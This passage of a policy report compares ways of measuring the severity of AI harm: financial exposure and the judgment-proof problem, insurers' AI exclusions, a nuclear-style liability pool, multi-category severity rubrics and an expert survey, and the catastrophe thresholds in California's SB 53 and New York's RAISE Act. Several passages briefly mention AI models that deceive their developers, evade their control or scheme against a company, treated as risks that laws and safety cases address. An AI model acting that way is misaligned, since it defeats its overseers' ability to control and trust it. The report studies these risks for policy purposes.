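Defenders of exposure can reasonably reply that harm to outsiders tends to hurt the firm too. Angry voters elect people who regulate it, attorneys general sue it, and customers leave. Chakravorti also thinks that shareholders may eventually bear these costs. A careful estimate of exposure would therefore include them. But the firm bears them only when the victims can make enough trouble. That depends on how badly they were hurt, but also on publicity and political influence, and the Kenyan moderator has no vote in the country where the developer is based.

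### Losses larger than the firm

Shavell's paper on the judgment proof problem also shows how limited assets can lead a firm to spend too little on care. Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and H the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H. A firm that is liable for any harm it causes can lose no more than its assets A, so when A is smaller than H, it minimizes x + p(x) × A instead and spends less on care than is best for society.

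In an invented example, an AI developer is worth $50 billion, and its new system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected social cost is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $50 million, or 5% of that. A $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $800 million better off and the developer at least $150 million worse off.

Exposure can also rank this risk below a less serious one. Suppose the same developer has a second fault with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The developer could pay that in full, so its expected payment is $100 million, twice as much as for the trillion-dollar risk. A manager who ranked the two by exposure would fix the second fault first, although its expected social cost is a tenth as large and its potential loss is a hundredth as large.

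Shavell found that the problem is less severe when courts hold firms liable only for negligence. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would halve the trillion-dollar risk. A developer that had to pay for every accident would save only $25 million by installing it, so it wouldn't. Under a negligence rule, the developer would install it if doing so would satisfy the court that it had been careful, because it would then avoid the entire $50 million. The rule improves the developer's behavior but makes exposure an even worse measure of severity, because the developer's exposure falls to zero while a 1-in-2,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss remains.

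The judgment proof problem mostly concerns small firms and very large losses, because the leading developers can now pay for ordinary accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. That would cover almost any accident that an AI system has caused so far, but only about 13% of a trillion-dollar loss. Victims might not get all of it, because Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and its suppliers would compete with victims for the money in a bankruptcy.

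Insurance could raise the cap, but a firm in this position has little reason to buy enough of it. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. The rest of the premium would protect other people. This is why some scholars want to make insurance compulsory. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends doing so for certain uses of AI, alongside strict liability and wider punitive damages. Such a requirement would depend on insurers being willing to sell the cover, and many have been becoming less willing to do so.

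### Insurers withdraw from AI risk

Most business insurance policies date from before generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI damage that they never priced. In 2025, Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three clauses for excluding such damage from coverage, available from January 2026. Jergler (2026) writes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The other two each exclude part of that list.

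More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed wording that would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI in the complaint. Insurers that receive approval may still choose not to use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its clause.

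The insurers' caution is understandable, because a defect in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, and insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk and found that it fails three and strains five. Two of the failures are that insurers can't bound the largest possible loss and can't see how a customer really uses AI.

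An insurance exclusion changes who pays for an accident. Suppose a small company's AI system injures customers, causing $10 million of harm, all of which they can prove in court. The company has $2 million in assets and a policy that pays everything above the first $500,000.

| Who bears the $10 million | With AI cover | With an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $9.5 million | $0 |
| Company | $0.5 million | $2 million |
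| Injured customers | $0 | $8 million |

The insurer's exposure to the accident has fallen to zero, and total payments have fallen from $10 million to $2 million, but the injuries are the same. An analyst who used insured losses to track the severity of AI accidents would conclude that the accidents had become much milder.

A court ruling helped Meta's insurers in a similar way. In February 2026, a Delaware judge decided that more than 20 of them had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims that it had designed its platforms to be addictive. Meta still had to face those claims, and the ruling did nothing for the people who said the platforms had harmed them.

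Exclusions can still affect how many accidents happen. The small company in the table now stands to lose $2 million instead of $500,000, so it has more reason to be careful, or to stop using the system. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that if AI proves too risky to insure, developers will have an incentive to agree on clearer safety standards. But a company without cover has no insurer watching it. After issuing a policy, insurers gain from every accident they prevent, and the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers that run safety training and monitor how people drive.

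How well insurers would do this for AI is uncertain. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance, the closest precedent, and concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who are also insurance scholars, think worries about uninsurable AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow. That market exists, but CSIS puts its highest coverage limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

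Developers themselves can't buy much more insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. For the $50 billion developer in the earlier example, that much cover would add $300,000 to the $50 million expected payment. Anthropic's prospectus says that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. But it does give investors reason not to rely on Anthropic's policies or the insurance market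 to pay for the largest losses.

### Four proposals to bring insurers back

CSIS wants insurers to cover AI again, mainly because it fears that businesses won't adopt what they can't insure. It makes four proposals:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots do, while a new law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
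- State insurance commissioners and federal agencies should form a working group on exclusions. It would recommend how broad they should be, map which losses businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress should prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses, with developers and insurers paying first and the government last.
- Governments should license independent organizations to verify AI systems, and speed up work on the standards they would check against.

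Of the four proposals, the database would do the most to make exposure a better guide to severity. People can't claim for harms they haven't noticed or traced, and a public record of incidents would help them do both. It would help less with diffuse harms, because a company is unlikely to report something it doesn't recognize as an incident. None of the four would let people claim for losing a little trust in what they read.

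Verification could lower a developer's financial exposure without reducing the harm its system could do. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that the developer of a verified system isn't liable for harms in the category the verifier checked, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. This may be a fair exchange if verification makes systems much safer. But the developer's exposure would fall as soon as the system was certified, even if the verifier had missed something. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

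### The nuclear precedent

The backstop CSIS proposes has a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear power plants, and companies wouldn't build them without cover. Congress therefore limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, with insurers paying the first $60 million and the government the rest.

The industry now funds almost all of the coverage itself. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments of up to about $25 million. With about 95 reactors and a surcharge for legal costs, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion.

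This closes several gaps between harm and payment. Victims can collect from a pool much larger than many operators could provide. After a serious release of radiation, the Act also lets them claim without proving that the operator was careless, and gives them three years to do so from when they discover an injury, regardless of the state's time limit. Each owner also has a reason to care how well the others run their plants, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

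The $16 billion is also a limit on liability. Above it, the Act commits Congress to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but not to any particular amount. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978, partly because it expected Congress to help. That help might not be enough. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. Excluding decommissioning the plant, which Price-Anderson wouldn't cover, the figure was still around $120 billion, more than seven times the American limit. Even under this scheme, an operator's exposure would be the same for a $20 billion accident as for a $200 billion one.

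Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on nuclear insurance. A July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers, which CSIS draws on, outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $30 billion, a $1 trillion catastrophe would leave about 97% of the loss to the government or the victims. CSIS also sees a practical difficulty in copying the nuclear model, because nuclear plants are few, in known locations and regulated by a single agency, whereas tens of thousands of businesses build on the same few AI models. If one of those models failed everywhere at once, officials would first have to decide which losses belonged to the same accident.

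## The case for grading several kinds of harm

Estimating social cost requires a price for every harm, and violations of rights and privacy usually have no price. Some researchers therefore grade each kind of harm on its own scale, with financial loss as one of several. A discriminatory system can then count as serious even if nobody can say what the discrimination cost.

### From a list of harms to a rubric

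This approach grew out of attempts to catalog AI incidents. Hoffmann and Frase developed the CSET AI Harm Framework, named after their research center, from a year of labeling about 100 incidents. They separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree much more readily about tangible harm. For example, an observer might see a child cry at a violent YouTube video, but the video could also harm a child who doesn't cry. The framework lists common categories, including physical injury, financial loss, unequal treatment, and violations of privacy or democratic norms, and users can add their own. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a later version.

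Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a scale that fills this gap by rating the severity of harm in ten categories based on CSET's. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on both for a rubric with ten kinds of harm and five levels. Five of its columns, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms | Privacy |
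|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
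| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Oppression on a global scale | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

The other five columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, and human and civil rights.

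The financial column counts more than what a developer pays, so it is closer to social cost than to exposure. In the earlier example of two faulty tools, Tool A caused $2 million of harm and Tool B caused $50 million, and both would be graded Substantial. Grading the developers' exposure instead would keep Tool A at Substantial but move Tool B, whose developer paid $5,000, to Negligible.

### One event on several scales

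Suppose a city's transit police use AI cameras to choose which passengers to search. The system keeps picking out members of one ethnic group, and hackers then copy its records.

| Kind of harm | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Nobody was hurt | 1 Negligible |
| Financial loss | The city spent $700,000 on warning passengers and replacing the software | 2 Minor |
| Differential treatment | Officers searched thousands of people from one ethnic group without good reason | 3 Substantial |
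| Democratic norms | No effect | 1 Negligible |
| Privacy | Hackers copied face records of 1.2 million passengers | 4 Severe |

When several types of harm are possible, MIT FutureTech tells raters to use the highest level, so this event is Severe. A rater who used only the financial column would call it Minor. To be rated Severe on financial harm alone, it would have to cost at least $100 million.

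Under this rule, only the highest level counts. The event would still be Severe if the police had searched people fairly, but it would drop to Substantial if the hackers had copied 900,000 records instead of 1.2 million.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule works only if the levels mean the same thing in every column. Mylius doesn't claim that they do, and offers the scale only as a relative measure within each category. But a rater who picks the highest level is assuming that a 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for discrimination. The rubric therefore treats some harms of different kinds as equivalent, much as Sunstein says every safety decision contains a price, and some of these equivalences are hard to defend. It rates election interference as Minor, the same as a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover as Severe, the same as a loss of $100 million.

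The rubric can also reverse a decision. In the earlier choice between preventing 40 serious injuries and preventing $50 million of fraud, pricing both in dollars put the injuries first. The rubric rates severe injuries without deaths as Minor and a $50 million loss as Substantial, which puts the fraud first. The order would be the same with 40,000 injuries, because the injury rating doesn't depend on how many there are.

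Supporters of rubrics reply that anyone who dislikes a cell can propose different wording, which is easier than disputing a single dollar total. They add that raters can publish the grade for every column and let readers weigh them. Publishing separate grades avoids the exchange rates between kinds of harm, but it no longer produces the ranking that someone with a limited budget needs.

### What 272 experts expected

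The largest use of the rubric so far is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 AI risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

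For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely each was over the next five years. An expert might give 5 points to Negligible, 10 to Minor, 30 to Substantial, 35 to Severe and 20 to Catastrophic. That is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3.55. Each expert did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

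Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The five with the highest mean severity were:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
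| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. Competitive dynamics are races that push developers to release unsafe systems.

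Risks with the same mean severity can differ greatly in expected harm. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean, but their chances of catastrophe differ by 4.9 percentage points. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, which is well inside the rubric's top range, that difference amounts to $49 billion in expected harm. The mean doesn't reflect this because every step up the scale counts equally in it, while each step up the financial column multiplies the loss by about 100 or more.

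Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: three of the risks in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The survey described the mitigations in a single sentence, so experts may have had very different policies in mind.

Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. AI users and other affected people had median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 on a five-point scale for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 to 4, which the study attributes to liability, reputational damage and regulatory action. Liability and regulatory action are close to what financial exposure means. Affected people scored only 2 to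 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies.

One expert wrote that a bank is highly vulnerable to bias in its AI, but the person it refuses a loan is extremely vulnerable. The study acknowledges a similar gap in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers reasons to protect the public. It argues that comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing.

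Not every expert agreed about responsibility. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because a manufacturer liable for every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. This dispute is about who ought to act, so more data won't settle it.

### How far to trust the survey

The experts may have relied on the financial column because money is easy to count, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. At least one comment suggests they did. An expert rating discrimination, which has its own column, justified the rating by predicting that the damage from biased AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, the threshold for the financial column's catastrophic level. If many experts worked this way, the survey is partly a ranking by money, though by total losses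 rather than any company's exposure.

The study also concedes that the levels may not match across columns. It suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than more than one million. In the financial column, catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought this too low, partly because some existing risks already cause that much damage every year. Raising the threshold to $100 billion left a gap, so a $50 billion loss now fits no level. A million deaths and $100 billion share the top level, which implies a value per death far below the one US regulators use.

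The percentages are averages of what experts believe, and nobody can yet check them against events. The intervals show how much an average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. The averages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the participants rated the risks they work on. Earlier studies found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study reports that its results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, but this is a loose check because estimates of 20% and 2% would count as agreeing.

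The survey didn't estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe. That chance would be about 85% if each risk independently had a 10% chance, but the risks aren't independent. For example, a pandemic that someone started with an AI's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Small changes in the estimates could also change the count of 18, since even false information, one of the five most severe risks, has an interval that extends below 10%.

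Slattery (2026), one of the study's authors, announced the results in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Vasco Grilo then asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, the experts may have been describing dangers that exist anyway and that people now associate with AI. This is a good objection for inequality and environmental harm, which have many other causes. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the systems that have them would not exist without AI.

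A rubric can also miss a harm it has no category for. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. The study suggests that the experts may have cared about something the rubric didn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own field stood out more to them. Psychological harm, an obvious result of overreliance, wasn't among the ten categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades past incidents on an expanded version of the scale, which now has 13 categories. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

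### Whether raters agree

A rubric is of little use if two people grade the same report differently. The tracker uses a language model to grade reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn mostly from news stories. In early spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for roughly 20% of incidents, and by more for a few. The differences were more common in the categories that rely on descriptions instead of numbers. Those are mostly the categories that justify having a rubric, since dollar amounts already measure financial loss.

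MIT now says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but doesn't report how often experts agree. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) has the best available figures on agreement between human raters. The raters read incident reports and answered a precise yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether an autonomous vehicle had injured someone. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The average kappa between humans was 0.56 for autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for harm from chatbots. If each rater had answered yes for half of the reports, a kappa of 0.56 would mean that they agreed on 78% of them.

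These samples are small, with three raters for one question and four for the other. The raters also judged whether a report describes a certain kind of harm, which is probably easier than judging how bad the harm was. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this, citing research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete.

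Raters can grade only the harms that reach them, and Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definitions. These filters resemble the steps between a harm and a payment, and they exclude many of the same cases. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

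The tracker grades one incident at a time, so MIT says it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The expert survey could include them because it asked about all the harm from a risk over five years. Grading several kinds of harm removes the need to price them, but it still misses diffuse harms if each grade covers a single event.

### Ranking harms without converting them to dollars

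Someone who has graded thousands of incidents still needs a way to say which kind of harm is worst overall. The grades are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not distances. Severe is worse than Substantial, but the scale doesn't say by how much. Vei and colleagues propose a score called AIH that is meant to use only this order. It plots the share of incidents at or below each level against that level's position on the scale, and takes the area under the curve. When straight lines join the points, the area works out as:

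AIH = (average position − ½) ÷ number of levels

A higher score means a larger share of incidents is near the top of the scale. *AI Harmonics* used a different collection of incidents and found that political and physical harms scored highest. It also reports that adding errors to the grades left the rankings stable.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies the score to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. The grades in that data have six positions, from 0 to 5, and a harm graded 1 in every incident would score 0.25. Among direct harms, malicious content scored highest at 0.36, financial loss fourth at 0.31, and environmental harm last at 0.25.

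The score needs no dollar values, but it still treats the levels as equally spaced. It depends on the average position, so moving an incident from 1 to 2 raises it as much as moving one from 4 to 5. Suppose one kind of harm causes 100 incidents, all graded 2, and another causes 100, of which 80 are graded 1 and 20 are graded 5. The first looks worse, scoring 0.42 against 0.38. If these were financial losses, the first group would have cost at most $100 million and the second at least $2 trillion. The ranking of two kinds of harm holds for any spacing only when one has at least as large a share of incidents at or above every level as the other.

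In the 2026 paper, Giudici and colleagues also try to combine three grades for each harm, one each for direct effects, indirect effects and effects that a rater inferred, using Lorenz zonoids. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally something such as income is spread across a population, and the Gini index reduces the curve to one number. A zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, as a solid shape that gets larger as they become more unequal. For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 for all three types of effect, and measured how unevenly they were spread across the levels.

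Environmental harm came first on this measure, although it had the lowest AIH score. This happened because the index is higher when incidents are concentrated at any one level, so swapping the numbers of incidents at levels 1 and 5 would leave it unchanged. If every incident had a grade of 1 for all three types of effect, one version of the index would be 0.462, and environmental harm's actual score was 0.461. In the tracker, level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so environmental harm ranks first because almost none of the incidents involved any. The other version of the index ranks all ten harms in exactly the reverse order of their AIH scores for direct effects.

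The paper states that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, and that people setting priorities should also look at AIH and at the incidents themselves. But it also suggests that the harms at the top of the list may deserve closer attention, and its data give little reason to start with them. AIH is the better guide to severity if it is acceptable to treat the steps between severity levels as equal. A developer can't use either measure to decide how much to spend on prevention, because that requires knowing how many Minor harms are as bad as one Severe harm.

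## The case for thresholds of deaths and very large losses

Anyone who grades many kinds of harm has to decide how a stolen face record compares with a rigged election. US lawmakers mostly avoided that problem in recent laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, by writing rules about events that kill or seriously injure dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. People who disagree about the rest of a severity rubric can usually agree that such an event is very bad.

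A developer's financial exposure stops rising once the loss exceeds what it can pay. A threshold of deaths avoids this problem because the number of people killed doesn't depend on the developer's assets or on whether the families sue.

Supporters like thresholds partly because outsiders can check them. Officials can count the dead after a disaster, whereas two careful people may grade the same report of discrimination differently. A number also makes a law harder to abuse. *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post defending an earlier California bill, gives the example of a governor who wants to shut down a chatbot over offensive posts. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the posts had caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The governor would have a better chance if the bill referred only to "serious harm".

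Attention is also scarce. Saeri and colleagues note that the US government's AI risk management framework directs organizations to triage because their resources are finite. In California, an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning what a model adds beyond older technology such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives this as the reason for the state's short list of catastrophic dangers. It also says that bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and job losses have already happened, and that the evidence for loss of control is less settled. Because the evidence for smaller harms is better, the case for putting catastrophes first depends on how large they would be.

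Supporters can add that other laws cover smaller harms. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly contrasts catastrophic risk with concerns such as misinformation and privacy. The eight states suing OpenAI were able to do so without a catastrophe. But a law doesn't guarantee a remedy. In the earlier example of two faulty tools, almost none of the $5 overcharges led to a payment.

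### What California and New York count as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" occurs. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

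- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

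Both laws define "catastrophic" risk to exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of software in which the frontier model didn't materially contribute to the harm. These exclusions are a reasonable way to decide what a developer should answer for, but a poor way to decide which harms are worst, because they have nothing to do with severity. If a model repeats instructions that anyone could find in a library and someone uses them to kill 60 people, the deaths are as bad as any others, but the risk is not "catastrophic" in the legal sense.

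Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency would probably count. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, because both laws exclude lost equity value. It is less clear whether lost income counts. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost $5.4 billion in lost revenue and extra expenses, but a court might decide that little of this was damage to property.

An AI version of that outage might fall outside the definition anyway. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against the company. The reviewers use CrowdStrike as a counterexample, because one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any cunning. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after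 faulty code sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. If an AI agent with permission to release software made either mistake today, the loss could reach $20 billion and still not be a catastrophe under either law, because the agent would not have built a weapon, committed a cyberattack or theft, or escaped anyone's control.

The threshold is also less clear before an accident than after one. Developers have to judge in advance whether a disaster is "foreseeable and material". A one-in-100 chance of 60 deaths probably qualifies and a one-in-a-billion chance probably doesn't, but neither law sets a cutoff between them. Large developers also choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, though the number 50 at least gives them all the same outcome to test for.

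These laws also require developers to report some smaller events. Developers must report any death or bodily injury that follows a loss of control, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Even when nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports could warn officials before a catastrophe. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required reports when a loss of control damaged property. Under the final text, developers wouldn't have to report a loss of control that cost $900 million and injured nobody, unless another reporting rule applied.

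The penalties create little financial exposure. California can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its law and $3 million for each later one. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue. If a large developer failed to report a $1 billion disaster in California, the maximum penalty for that violation would be 0.1% of the loss. A company that ranked risks by what it might owe under SB 53 would learn almost nothing about their severity.

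### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Harm from weapons had to include mass casualties to qualify, while other harms could qualify through either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. It covered a single cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a "series of cyberattacks", as well as other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. This last clause would have covered unforeseen dangers, but it would also have made the threshold less clear.

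Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that regulating only the largest models could make the public feel safer than it was, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. SB 53 doesn't fully resolve these objections. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although the legislature found that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

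SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year, but SB 53 does not adjust its own. With 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys today, so the property threshold will become easier to cross while the threshold of 50 people does not change.

### How many dollars equal a death

A single threshold can't rank the harms that fall on the same side of it. Under SB 53, for example, a $1.1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss are both catastrophic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends graded scales for deaths (such as 0 to 10 and 11 to 100) and for property damage.

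The UK's National Protective Security Authority, a government body that advises on physical and personnel security, already has a scale for harm with several levels. According to the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, harm is "severe" on this scale if a single incident causes an economic impact in the billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind had declined to set its own figure, so the reviewers combined this scale with New York's definition and chose a threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

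*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way to assess AI companies' safety policies, sets a much higher line of 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs to society. Each of these definitions puts a number of people beside a sum of money, and dividing one by the other gives an implied value per person:

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
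| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| UK scale, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 deaths | Billions of pounds | About £10 million, if the level starts at £1 billion |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | $10 million |
| MIT rubric, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

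The highest value per person is 200 times the lowest. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which is between the values in the first and third rows and 142 times the value in the last row.

Reading most of these pairs as prices would be unfair. SB 53 treats its limits of 50 people and $1 billion as alternatives, so deaths and property losses aren't added together. A disaster that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would exceed neither limit. If lawmakers had meant $20 million per person as an exchange rate, the deaths would count as $800 million and the total would be $1.7 billion. An earlier draft of the bill set the limits at 100 people and $1 billion. Lowering the first limit to 50 doubled the implied value per person, which is hard to explain as a new view of what a life is worth.

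The thresholds in the two research rubrics are no better as prices for harm to people. The 2024 grading rubric calls its threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and the MIT rubric implies different rates at different levels. Its Substantial level starts at one casualty or $1 million, which is ten times the amount per casualty implied by its top level.

Some scales do use an exchange rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) converts numbers of deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms. It matches one death with $10 million, 20 with $200 million and 700 with $7 billion, which is $10 million per death at every step. Readers may disagree with that figure, but they can use the scale to compare a deadly accident with a costly one.

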